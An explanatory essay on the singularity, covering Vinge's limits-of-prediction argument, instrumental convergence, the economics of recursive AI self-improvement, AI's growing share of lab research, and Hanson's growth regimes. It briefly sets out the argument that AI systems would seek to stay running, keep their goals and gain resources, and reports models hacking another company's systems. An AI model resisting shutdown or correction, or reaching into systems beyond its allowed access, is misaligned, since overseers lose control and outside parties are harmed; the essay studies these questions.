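Yudkowsky called Vinge's position the "event horizon" school and distinguished it from two others that use the word "singularity". The "accelerating change" school, which he associated with Ray Kurzweil, holds in its strong form that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive. The "intelligence explosion" school, in which he placed Good and himself, holds that the process Good described would quickly lead to superintelligence.

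The weaker forms of the three views support one another. Change is speeding up, smarter minds would make the future stranger, and better minds can help build better minds. The strong forms conflict. Suppose someone extends the historical trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to get a figure for 2099. A strict follower of Vinge would reply that nobody can give such a figure, because it depends on decisions that nobody can predict. A believer in the intelligence explosion would reply that the figure is much too low, because machines would be doing the research at machine speed. The second reply contradicts the first because it predicts something about the world after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

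It is consistent to use a trend to predict when superhuman intelligence will arrive and to expect the trend to stop being a guide afterwards, as Vinge did with hardware trends. But someone who uses Kurzweil's curves to show that AGI is near, and Vinge's argument to show that nothing can be said about what follows, needs to explain why the curves should be reliable until exactly that moment.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

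Yudkowsky's premise about Deep Blue is correct if it means exact prediction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, proves this. Anyone who could predict every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted, so a weaker player can't predict them all. They can still predict many of them, since even a beginner knows that a player who has just lost a queen will usually recapture if possible. The limit also applies only to unaided people, because someone with a second copy of the program could run it to see its move.

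Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would choose moves that tended to win. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as we grow more confident in a chess program's strength, we can predict the game's outcome with more confidence and its next move with less.

The Elo formula predicts chess results from the players' ratings, without any information about their moves. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should average 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points a game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. That comes to 0.76 for a lead of 200 points, 0.91 for 400 and 0.99 for 800. As the gap widens, a forecaster who knows only the two ratings can predict the result more accurately.

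People could predict some of what a superintelligence would bring about even if they couldn't predict what it would do next. If an AI system far better than any engineer set out to make solar panels cheaper, we could forecast that their price would fall without being able to describe the new panels. We could also forecast that no panel would deliver more energy than it received from sunlight, because physical limits apply to any mind.

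Outcomes are easier to predict in chess than they would usually be, because a game has only three possible results and the players care only about the result. Suppose a government asked a superhuman AI system to eradicate malaria. We could reasonably predict that malaria would decline. But the system might develop a vaccine, wipe out the mosquitoes or move people out of infected regions, and forecasts of insect numbers, migration and public trust would depend on which it chose. Knowing a system's goal helps us predict the quantity it is trying to change much more than it helps us predict anything else.

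Predicting the winner of a chess game also requires one side to be stronger. Two equal programs should average half a point each per game, however good they are. If rival states ran AI systems of similar ability against each other, an observer could expect both to perform very well but could not predict which would win.

Finally, chess programs can only make chess moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, noted that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do in the game, but knows that it won't knock over the board. We can rule that out because the program is narrow, which AGI by definition isn't.

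### When nobody knows the goals

The reply to Vinge depends on knowing the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. If they had secretly made it search for the quickest way to lose, anyone who assumed it was trying to win would have been wrong about almost every game, and wrong even more often if the program had been stronger.

Even among humans, reasoning from goals can mislead an excellent forecaster. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading to it were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, but it did not happen. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too purely rational a view of why events occur, perhaps because of his work on game theory.

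One way to predict what a smarter mind will do is to look for aims that would serve nearly any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name "instrumental convergence". A system built to prove theorems and one built to run a shipping line have very different goals, but both could achieve more with extra computing power and money, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Rewriting either system's goals would also make it less likely to achieve its present ones. An observer who knew neither goal could therefore predict that both systems would try to gain resources, improve themselves, stay in operation and keep their goals unchanged.

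The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this argument with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent would tend to choose if its basic desires had been picked at random. He found that the agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires as they are, and leaving more options open later. He did not find a bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, since an agent with random desires might want to own nothing or to no longer exist.

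No company will pick its AI system's goals at random, though. Developers train systems to do useful work, and more money and computing power help with most useful work, so the convergent aims are more likely in practice than in Gallow's model. But the prediction then depends on knowing roughly what developers want and on their training having worked, rather than on a logic that holds for almost any goal.

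Evolutionary reasoning is another way to predict what AI systems will do without knowing each one's goals. In 1998 Robin Hanson presented a paper that he said derived mathematical predictions about life after the singularity from first principles. Dan Clemmensen (1998) replied by email that the paper was well reasoned but began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motives of a superintelligence. An argument from competition could replace some of those assumptions. If many AI systems copied themselves and competed for resources, those best at gathering resources would become the most numerous, whatever goals most of them had at the start. This argument would not apply to a single system powerful enough to prevent competition.

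### What Vinge conceded

Later in 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge then replied to them, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians email list, whose members were interested in radical technological change.

Vinge wrote that commenters most often criticised his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He restated it as the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. In a later message (in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes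 will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair, because "less understandable" gives forecasters a reason to be less confident but doesn't identify any forecast they should abandon.

Part of the debate was whether humans would be to superhumans as goldfish are to humans. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He may be right, but it is easier to understand something afterwards than to predict it. Mathematicians can check proofs they would never have found. Similarly, people might understand everything a superintelligence did once it had explained itself, even if their forecasts had been useless.

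Hal Finney, another participant, questioned whether even insects fail completely at predicting humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps protect them from people who try to catch them, and fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside us. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple aspects of a superintelligence's behaviour without understanding its thoughts. But insects acquired these instincts through natural selection, over many generations in which individuals that behaved differently were more likely to die. Butterflies also have no instinct that lets them predict when someone is about to drain the marsh where they live. Similarly, the few things people could predict about a superintelligence might not be the ones that matter most to them.

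### Does the black hole comparison fit?

The terms "singularity" and "event horizon" come from mathematics and physics. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary of the region from which no light or other signal can escape. Inside it lies the singularity, where the equations of general relativity break down. Vinge told his critics that he had borrowed the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. He did not mean that anything would become infinite.

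An event horizon is a poor model for the limits of foresight. Physicists can calculate a horizon's radius from the black hole's mass (about three kilometres for one as heavy as the Sun), but nobody has a formula for how intelligent a machine must be before forecasts about it fail. The horizon also blocks information permanently, whereas people living through the arrival of superintelligence would see some of its effects and could revise their forecasts every month.

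The black hole comparison also gives less support than its users suppose to the idea that nothing can be predicted. Physicists can't see inside a black hole, but once it has settled down they can describe its outward behaviour completely with its mass, spin and electric charge. They can predict the orbit of a nearby star without knowing what fell in. As with the chess player, some large-scale predictions are possible without knowing the details.

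### One moment or a gradual loss

Vinge expected warning signs, such as the automation of increasingly high-level work, but thought the change itself would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He imagined the world transformed a month or two after the first superhuman machine, or even a day or two.

The chess argument doesn't support a single moment when prediction fails. A club player already can't predict a grandmaster's moves, so the limit doesn't begin at human level. It appears wherever one mind is better than another at a given task, and grows with the difference. Machines passed the best humans at chess in 1997 and at other tasks in other years. Forecasters would lose the ability to predict machines' choices one field at a time, perhaps over decades if progress was slow. Only a very rapid rise in general ability would make this loss feel like a single event.

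Speed alone could produce a similar effect, even if nobody built a mind beyond human understanding. Suppose that a forecaster can foresee, tolerably well, as much change as now happens in ten years. If change became ten times faster, the same skill would cover only one year, and at a hundred times faster it would cover about five weeks. Vinge described a mild case. When he began writing, it was easy to think of ideas that would take decades to spread through the culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. (He allowed that he might just be getting old and losing his imagination.)

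Michael Lorrey, who took part in the 1998 discussion, argued that the singularity is only the limit of what a given person can imagine, so it moves ahead of them and they never reach it. He thought a society using the internet was already past the singularity from the viewpoint of people in some isolated communities. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience a horizon rather than a singularity. But he thought the change might be too great to count as one person moving ahead, much as we wouldn't normally describe a child as an enhanced embryo. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, but described the transition as a continuous exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. If he is right, the singularity doesn't block all foresight, since people inside it are still making forecasts.

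Another participant, Damien Sullivan, thought that superhuman intelligence had arrived long ago as companies and markets. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. A chief executive makes decisions using information that thousands of other people have processed, and the consequences are too complex for any individual to grasp. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had also placed the gentlest version of the singularity centuries in the past.

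Institutions offer a partial test of the argument. Nobody outside a large bank can say which trades it will make next week, and probably no single person inside it can either. Yet analysts can predict that it will seek profits and usually hold the reserves that regulators require, because they know its goals and constraints. Its worst failures are harder to predict, often because its managers had different goals from the ones outsiders assumed. The chess case is similar, and prediction there also depends on knowing the goals.

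But a company works at human speed, and its employees can explain its plans or leak them. Its directors, like everyone else, also need food, sleep and a habitable country, which rules out many strange decisions. An AI system might have none of these features. A superintelligence could also far outperform any company, so we can learn more from companies about the lead-up to superintelligence than about what it would do once it existed.

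How unpredictable the result looked would also depend on what the forecaster measured. Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities". He wrote that no science-fiction writer could tell stories about such a world, but an economist might see only a modest increase in national output.

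## Could AI research that speeds itself up cause a break?

I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. He did not allow for improvements becoming harder to find. If each improvement takes ten times as much work as the last, and each new machine is only twice as good at research, progress slows even though machines do all the research.

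Economists have an equation that sets these two effects against each other. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technology in general, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Let *A* stand for the level of AI technology, such as how efficiently algorithms use computing power, and *S* for the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

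d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *S*^λ

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises. The exponent λ measures how much added effort increases that speed. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is zero, constant effort raises *A* by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same amount every year, so the percentage increase shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth there has required more and more research.

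AI could supply that extra research itself. Suppose AI systems do all the work on a fixed stock of chips, so that algorithms twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers. Then *S* rises in step with *A*, and putting *A* in place of *S* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *A*^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, so growth accelerates without outside help. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows.

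### Two worked cases

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). When λ−β is 0.5, that factor is about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. The times form a geometric series that sums to 1/(1−0.71), or about 3.4 years. Growth like this, with infinitely many doublings in a finite time, is called hyperbolic.

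When λ−β is −0.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last, and the total time has no limit.

| Level of *A* | Years needed if λ−β = 0.5 | Years needed if λ = β | Years needed if λ−β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 8 times | 2.2 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 32 times | 2.8 | 5 | 11.2 |
| 1,024 times | 3.3 | 10 | 75 |
| About a million times | 3.4 | 20 | about 2,500 |

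The fastest and slowest cases in the three columns reach eightfold growth in *A* only about two years apart, and a forecaster with noisy data might not be able to distinguish them. Over the next seven doublings, the gap grows to more than 70 years.

### Why nothing would become infinite

The infinity in the first case comes from the equation's assumption that every tiny gain in *A* immediately speeds up the search for the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examined what happens without that assumption. Real AI research goes in rounds. A system helps design its successor, which the company must train and test before it can start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

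If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each improves the system by a finite amount, so the system is still finite at the end of the year. To reach infinity by a fixed date, a company would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the time each round takes must shrink quickly towards zero. If the first round takes half a year, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, they will all be over within a year. But if the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the rounds shrink too slowly and the total time grows without limit. Ord proves that if the rounds shrink fast enough, even a small fixed gain from each is enough to reach infinity.

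He thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could get close to zero. Designing the next generation of chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the initial training of a large model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but that software contributes only a small part of an AI system's research ability, so the gains from rewriting it would soon run out unless the model itself improved.

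A minimum generation time keeps *A* finite in the first worked case, but a forecast of one doubling a year would still be far too low. Suppose each doubling takes one round, and no round can be shorter than a month. The doublings speed up as before until the eighth, which takes just over a month and ends after 3.2 years, with *A* at 256 times its starting level. After that, *A* doubles every month, reaching about 1,000 times its starting level at 3.4 years, when the equation gives infinity. Monthly doubling multiplies *A* by 4,096 every year, while the forecast multiplies it by two.

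Ord therefore separates growth that would reach infinity at a finite date from growth that only outpaces every exponential. He thinks the second is much more likely. If a measure of intelligence rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating but never reach infinity. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up with automation, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take a year.

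A performance measure can also go to infinity while a system's abilities remain limited. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which goes to infinity when a machine stops making mistakes, even though its success rate only reaches 100%. Ord points out that the length of task an AI system can complete, a popular measure of progress, behaves similarly. It could go to infinity for routine computer work while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

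### What would slow the loop

Computing power is the limit researchers discuss most. AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how far research labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

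Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues explain that, in the extreme case, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually get no benefit from new algorithms, because they would need more computing power than it had. A more hopeful explanation for the finding is that researchers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips. If chips had been scarce, they might have found different ones.

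AI will probably also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for the first step by a factor of a thousand but can't improve the second, the total falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the second step. A step can also be close to a limit. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result "growth spurts", in which AI progress accelerates and then stalls until AI becomes useful for the remaining step.

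The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because Claude now produces so much code.

Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on data. Beren Millidge has argued that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data, in which case a shortage could hold it back. Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024 that most such progress lets models get more out of the same data. This may differ between fields. AI systems can generate their own practice problems for proofs and computer programs, because software can check the results automatically, but not for tasks where nobody has a reliable way to score the result.

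Physical limits would eventually constrain an intelligence explosion. Even the best possible silicon chip can do only so much computation with a given amount of energy, and expanding beyond the solar system would be slow. But AI could become far more capable than it is today before reaching these limits, so they give forecasters little reason to rule out a break in the 2030s.

People can also interrupt the loop. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

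Better models can also ease several of these limits by bringing in more revenue or investment, which the company can spend on more chips and data. This feedback loop is slower than the one through algorithms because it requires building chips and data centres. A company could benefit from it long before AI had a visible effect on the whole economy.

### How large are the returns to research?

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but researchers can infer their ratio from past growth rates. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology (*A*) is *A*^(−β) × *S*^λ, where *S* is research effort. This rate stays steady when β times the growth rate of *A* equals λ times the growth rate of *S*, because the drag from harder ideas then cancels the boost from added effort. When growth is steady, λ/β therefore equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *S*. If algorithms have been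 improving faster than research effort has been growing, λ is greater than β, and a fully automated version of the same research would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of both rates. They assume that total effort has tripled each year, because the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the number of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of how fast algorithms have improved vary much more. The last column below shows each estimate divided by the growth rate of effort, both continuously compounded.

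| Estimated improvement in algorithms | Factor per year | λ/β if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3 | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 | 2.1 |

The published figures fall on both sides of 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. If effort had only doubled each year, the same estimate would give 1.6. Their method also assumes steady growth, but effort may have jumped recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms don't improve correspondingly faster, the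 ratio is lower than estimates based on older data.

Even with better data on growth rates, we could not tell how quickly an explosion would unfold, because that depends on the difference between λ and β rather than their ratio. Values of 1 and 0.8 have the same ratio as 0.5 and 0.4. But if the first doubling takes one year, the total time for all doublings is finite in both cases, at about eight years for the first pair and about fifteen for the second.

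Ord also cautions that whether growth runs away depends on the returns at every future level of *A*, which nobody can measure today. Returns that look explosive now could later fall, and weak returns could improve. He therefore treats present measurements as limited evidence and recommends tracking how they change, along with how short companies can make the generation time.

### How much AI research AI already does

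The equations above assume that AI does all the research. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Lines merged per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. These figures show that Anthropic's engineers now work very differently, but they are much weaker evidence about the speed of research, because AI-written code may be longer than it needs to be and someone still has to decide what to build.

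Anthropic tried to measure the work more broadly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September. The company grouped about 15,000 research and development tasks from July 2026 into 542 categories, according to iProfesional's *Anthropic midió cuánto trabajo hace Claude y ya llega al 26%*. It drew on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It then rated the work on the research group Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale, where 0 means no AI involvement and 5 means AI working with no human in the loop.

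At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level on 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February. On more than 90% of the research, it either did large parts of the task under close human direction or worked more independently. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

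The rise in six months is striking, but Anthropic rated its own work and product. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems judge work done by AI.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose all tasks take equally long, and Claude finishes its 26% instantly while the rest take as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, AI would have to finish 90% of the tasks instantly. Claude's actual speedup could be smaller than 1.35 times, because people still supervise the tasks it leads, or larger, because it also speeds up many of the others.

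In early September 2026, OpenAI claimed that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities.

Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain, according to the document that accompanied the company's Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. People are poor judges of such gains, though. A 2025 METR study of experienced programmers found that AI made them less productive. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample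 was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

AI systems have had mixed results on tests of research skill. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and found that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for its 2025 models. In companies' own tests, AI systems beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but often failed at complex debugging. Trehan and Chopra studied four attempts at autonomous research and found that the systems had weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

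Outside evaluators have begun to examine the companies' internal evidence. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, and the public debate still relies heavily on figures that companies choose to release.

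### How strong the feedback must be

Cunningham and colleagues combined these kinds of evidence into a rough test of whether AI progress could now accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score. If λ/β is 1, the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

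They then compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, research became about 9% more productive per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made it more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, although the gain per point seems to be growing.

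The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only the human part of research, so the true gain per point may be well below 9%. But the threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. The calculation is therefore much more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for determining whether AI companies are above the threshold.

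Extrapolated trends could fail well before the loop could sustain itself. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds enough research effort to produce another half-doubling. That half-doubling produces a further quarter, and so on, so one doubling eventually becomes 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two doublings. As long as staff and chips keep growing as before, algorithms eventually improve at twice the old rate. More generally, if each doubling directly produces a further fraction *f* of a doubling, the growth rate is eventually multiplied by 1/(1−*f*).

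| Strength of the feedback, *f* | Growth rate compared with no feedback | Yearly improvement, if it was threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 9-fold |
| 0.67 | 3 times | 27-fold |
| 0.9 | 10 times | about 59,000-fold |
| 1 or more | no steady rate; growth keeps accelerating | no fixed figure |

A gain of 9% per point corresponds to an *f* of nearly 0.6, which would eventually more than double the growth rate. If Anthropic's staff had only become twice as productive, *f* would be about 0.3 and the growth rate would rise by about 40%. These increases would take several rounds of research to arrive, and the limits on computing power could make them smaller. Still, if *f* is near one half, a forecast that extends the growth rate from before coding assistants is likely to be too low.

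For any value of *f* below 1, progress still depends on outside inputs. If companies stopped adding researchers and chips, AI would keep doing research, but each doubling would take longer than the last and the trend would break downwards. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which can't continue indefinitely in an economy that grows by a few per cent. If the growth in computing power ends while *f* is still below 1, forecasts that extend today's trends will overestimate progress.

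In 2025, forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. When METR asked for the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, the median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These predictions are compatible, since a system could do all the work of building its successor and still run into diminishing returns.

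Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think such an acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks that software can check, such as programming and mathematics, because improving algorithms requires those skills. Abilities that are harder to score, including the judgement that leads to major breakthroughs, could lag behind. Trends in mathematics and programming could then break years before trends in most other work, unless the faster systems found a way of learning that also worked for everything else.

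## Would AGI push economic growth off its historical path?

Most forecasts of incomes, tax receipts and energy use assume that economies will keep growing by a few per cent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. In the Middle Ages a doubling took centuries. Robin Hanson used such past changes in growth rates to forecast another one.

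### Hanson's growth regimes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated economic history as a series of growth regimes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly steady rate. His data were estimates of world output over two million years, most compiled by the economist Brad De Long. De Long inferred the early figures from estimates of population, since nearly everyone then lived close to subsistence.

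In the model Hanson preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years under foraging and every 909 years once farming took over around 4900 BC. The model's doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, which is faster than the world economy has yet doubled. The difference arises because, in the model, industry is still mixed with the slower regime before it, and the crossover between them comes in 2020.

Hanson assumed that the next regime would speed up growth by about as much as an earlier one had. Farming's doubling time was about 250 times shorter than foraging's, and industry's was about 144 times shorter than farming's. He also used the growth of animal brains before humans, which was about 150 times slower than growth under foraging. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next regime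 would begin, he assumed that industry would last for about as many doublings as an earlier regime had. The answer ranged from 1976 to 2120, depending on which regime he used and how he counted.

Two transitions are very little evidence, and the third case isn't an economy. The result also depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson's other model fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it adds a regime between farming and industry in which output doubled every 58 years. The speed-ups then range from less than fourfold to about 270-fold, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years (growth of 19% a year).

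In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson used rounder figures, with speed-ups of between 60 and 250 times and a current doubling time of 15 years. He concluded that the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month", but those figures give three weeks to three months.

Hanson tested his models on the twentieth century using only data up to 1900. The model with the extra regime predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. His preferred model has also done badly since he published it. Its parameters imply that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled. Hanson also became more cautious. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century, but in the abstract of the December version (Hanson,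 2000) he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

Other writers see one long acceleration instead of a few separate regimes. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. After 1975, doublings took 20 years or more. On this view, the last fifty years are the exception, because growth stopped accelerating. A smooth curve of this kind fitted Hanson's data much worse than his own models did, with an average error of 10%, and reached infinity in 2004. But the data can't settle the matter. One participant in the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a statistical model of the same history, wrote that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to ordinary argument. *Historical economic growth trends*,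 by the research group AI Impacts, found it unclear whether forecasters should extend the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

History shows that a growth rate can rise a hundredfold. We need to know how AGI could cause such a rise before we can say whether it would.

### Workers that a factory can build

Investment can give an economy more machines and buildings, but not more workers. Doubling the machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter, because there are too few workers to use them all. Each further round of investment adds proportionally less, and growth then has to come from better technology.

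*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains both the long acceleration of economic growth and its end by the link between output and population. For most of the past 10,000 years, extra output fed extra people, who produced more and had more ideas. Then families in richer countries began having fewer children, so higher output stopped leading to a larger workforce. AGI would restore the link, because output could pay for more AI workers. Hanson adds that machines need no childhood or schooling, and thinks that making workers on demand could by itself double or quadruple growth rates.

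To produce fast growth, machines that can do everything a worker does must also be cheap compared with what they produce. Suppose a machine worker costs $50,000, including its tools and workplace, produces $100,000 worth of goods a year and lasts about ten years. If its owners reinvest a fifth of what it produces, each machine pays for 0.4 of a new one every year. A tenth of the machines wear out each year, so their number and their output both grow by 30% a year, and this can continue without any new inventions. But if each machine costs $200,000, the same investment pays for only 0.1 of a new one, which just replaces those that wear out, and growth from this source is zero.

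Now suppose that machines can do only 90% of the work, and that the number of humans doing the rest never changes. Growth then depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. If it is above 1, plentiful work can largely replace scarce work, but if it is below 1, the two are complements and the scarce work limits total output. The table continues the example with $50,000 machines and shows how fast output is growing as their number rises.

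| Number of machine workers | Machines do everything | Machines do 90%, elasticity 1 | Machines do 90%, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 30% a year | 27% a year | 27% a year |
| 10 times as many | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| 30 times as many | 30% | 17% | about 0% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output stops growing at just under eight times its starting level. With an elasticity of 1, output would stop growing only after rising about 260,000-fold, and the economy would run short of land or energy long before then. How much the same 10% of human work limits growth therefore depends on the elasticity, and it can't be predicted from the initial growth rate.

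### What the models find

In 2018, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined how automation and scarce work together affect growth. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), they found that automating research could raise the growth rate or even produce a singularity under some conditions. But they also found that an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow slowly if the few remaining tasks were essential and hard to improve. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a rising share of spending.

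Davidson considered whether explosive growth, which he defined as more than 30% a year, could happen by 2100. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave it a 30% probability if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. They also describe a model that Hanson built from the economics of machine labour rather than from his historical pattern. Growth in that model rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves. Output would then double in about two years, which would still upset almost every economic forecast but is around fifty times slower than Hanson's most famous figure, a doubling every two weeks. His model therefore supports an acceleration much better than it supports that figure.

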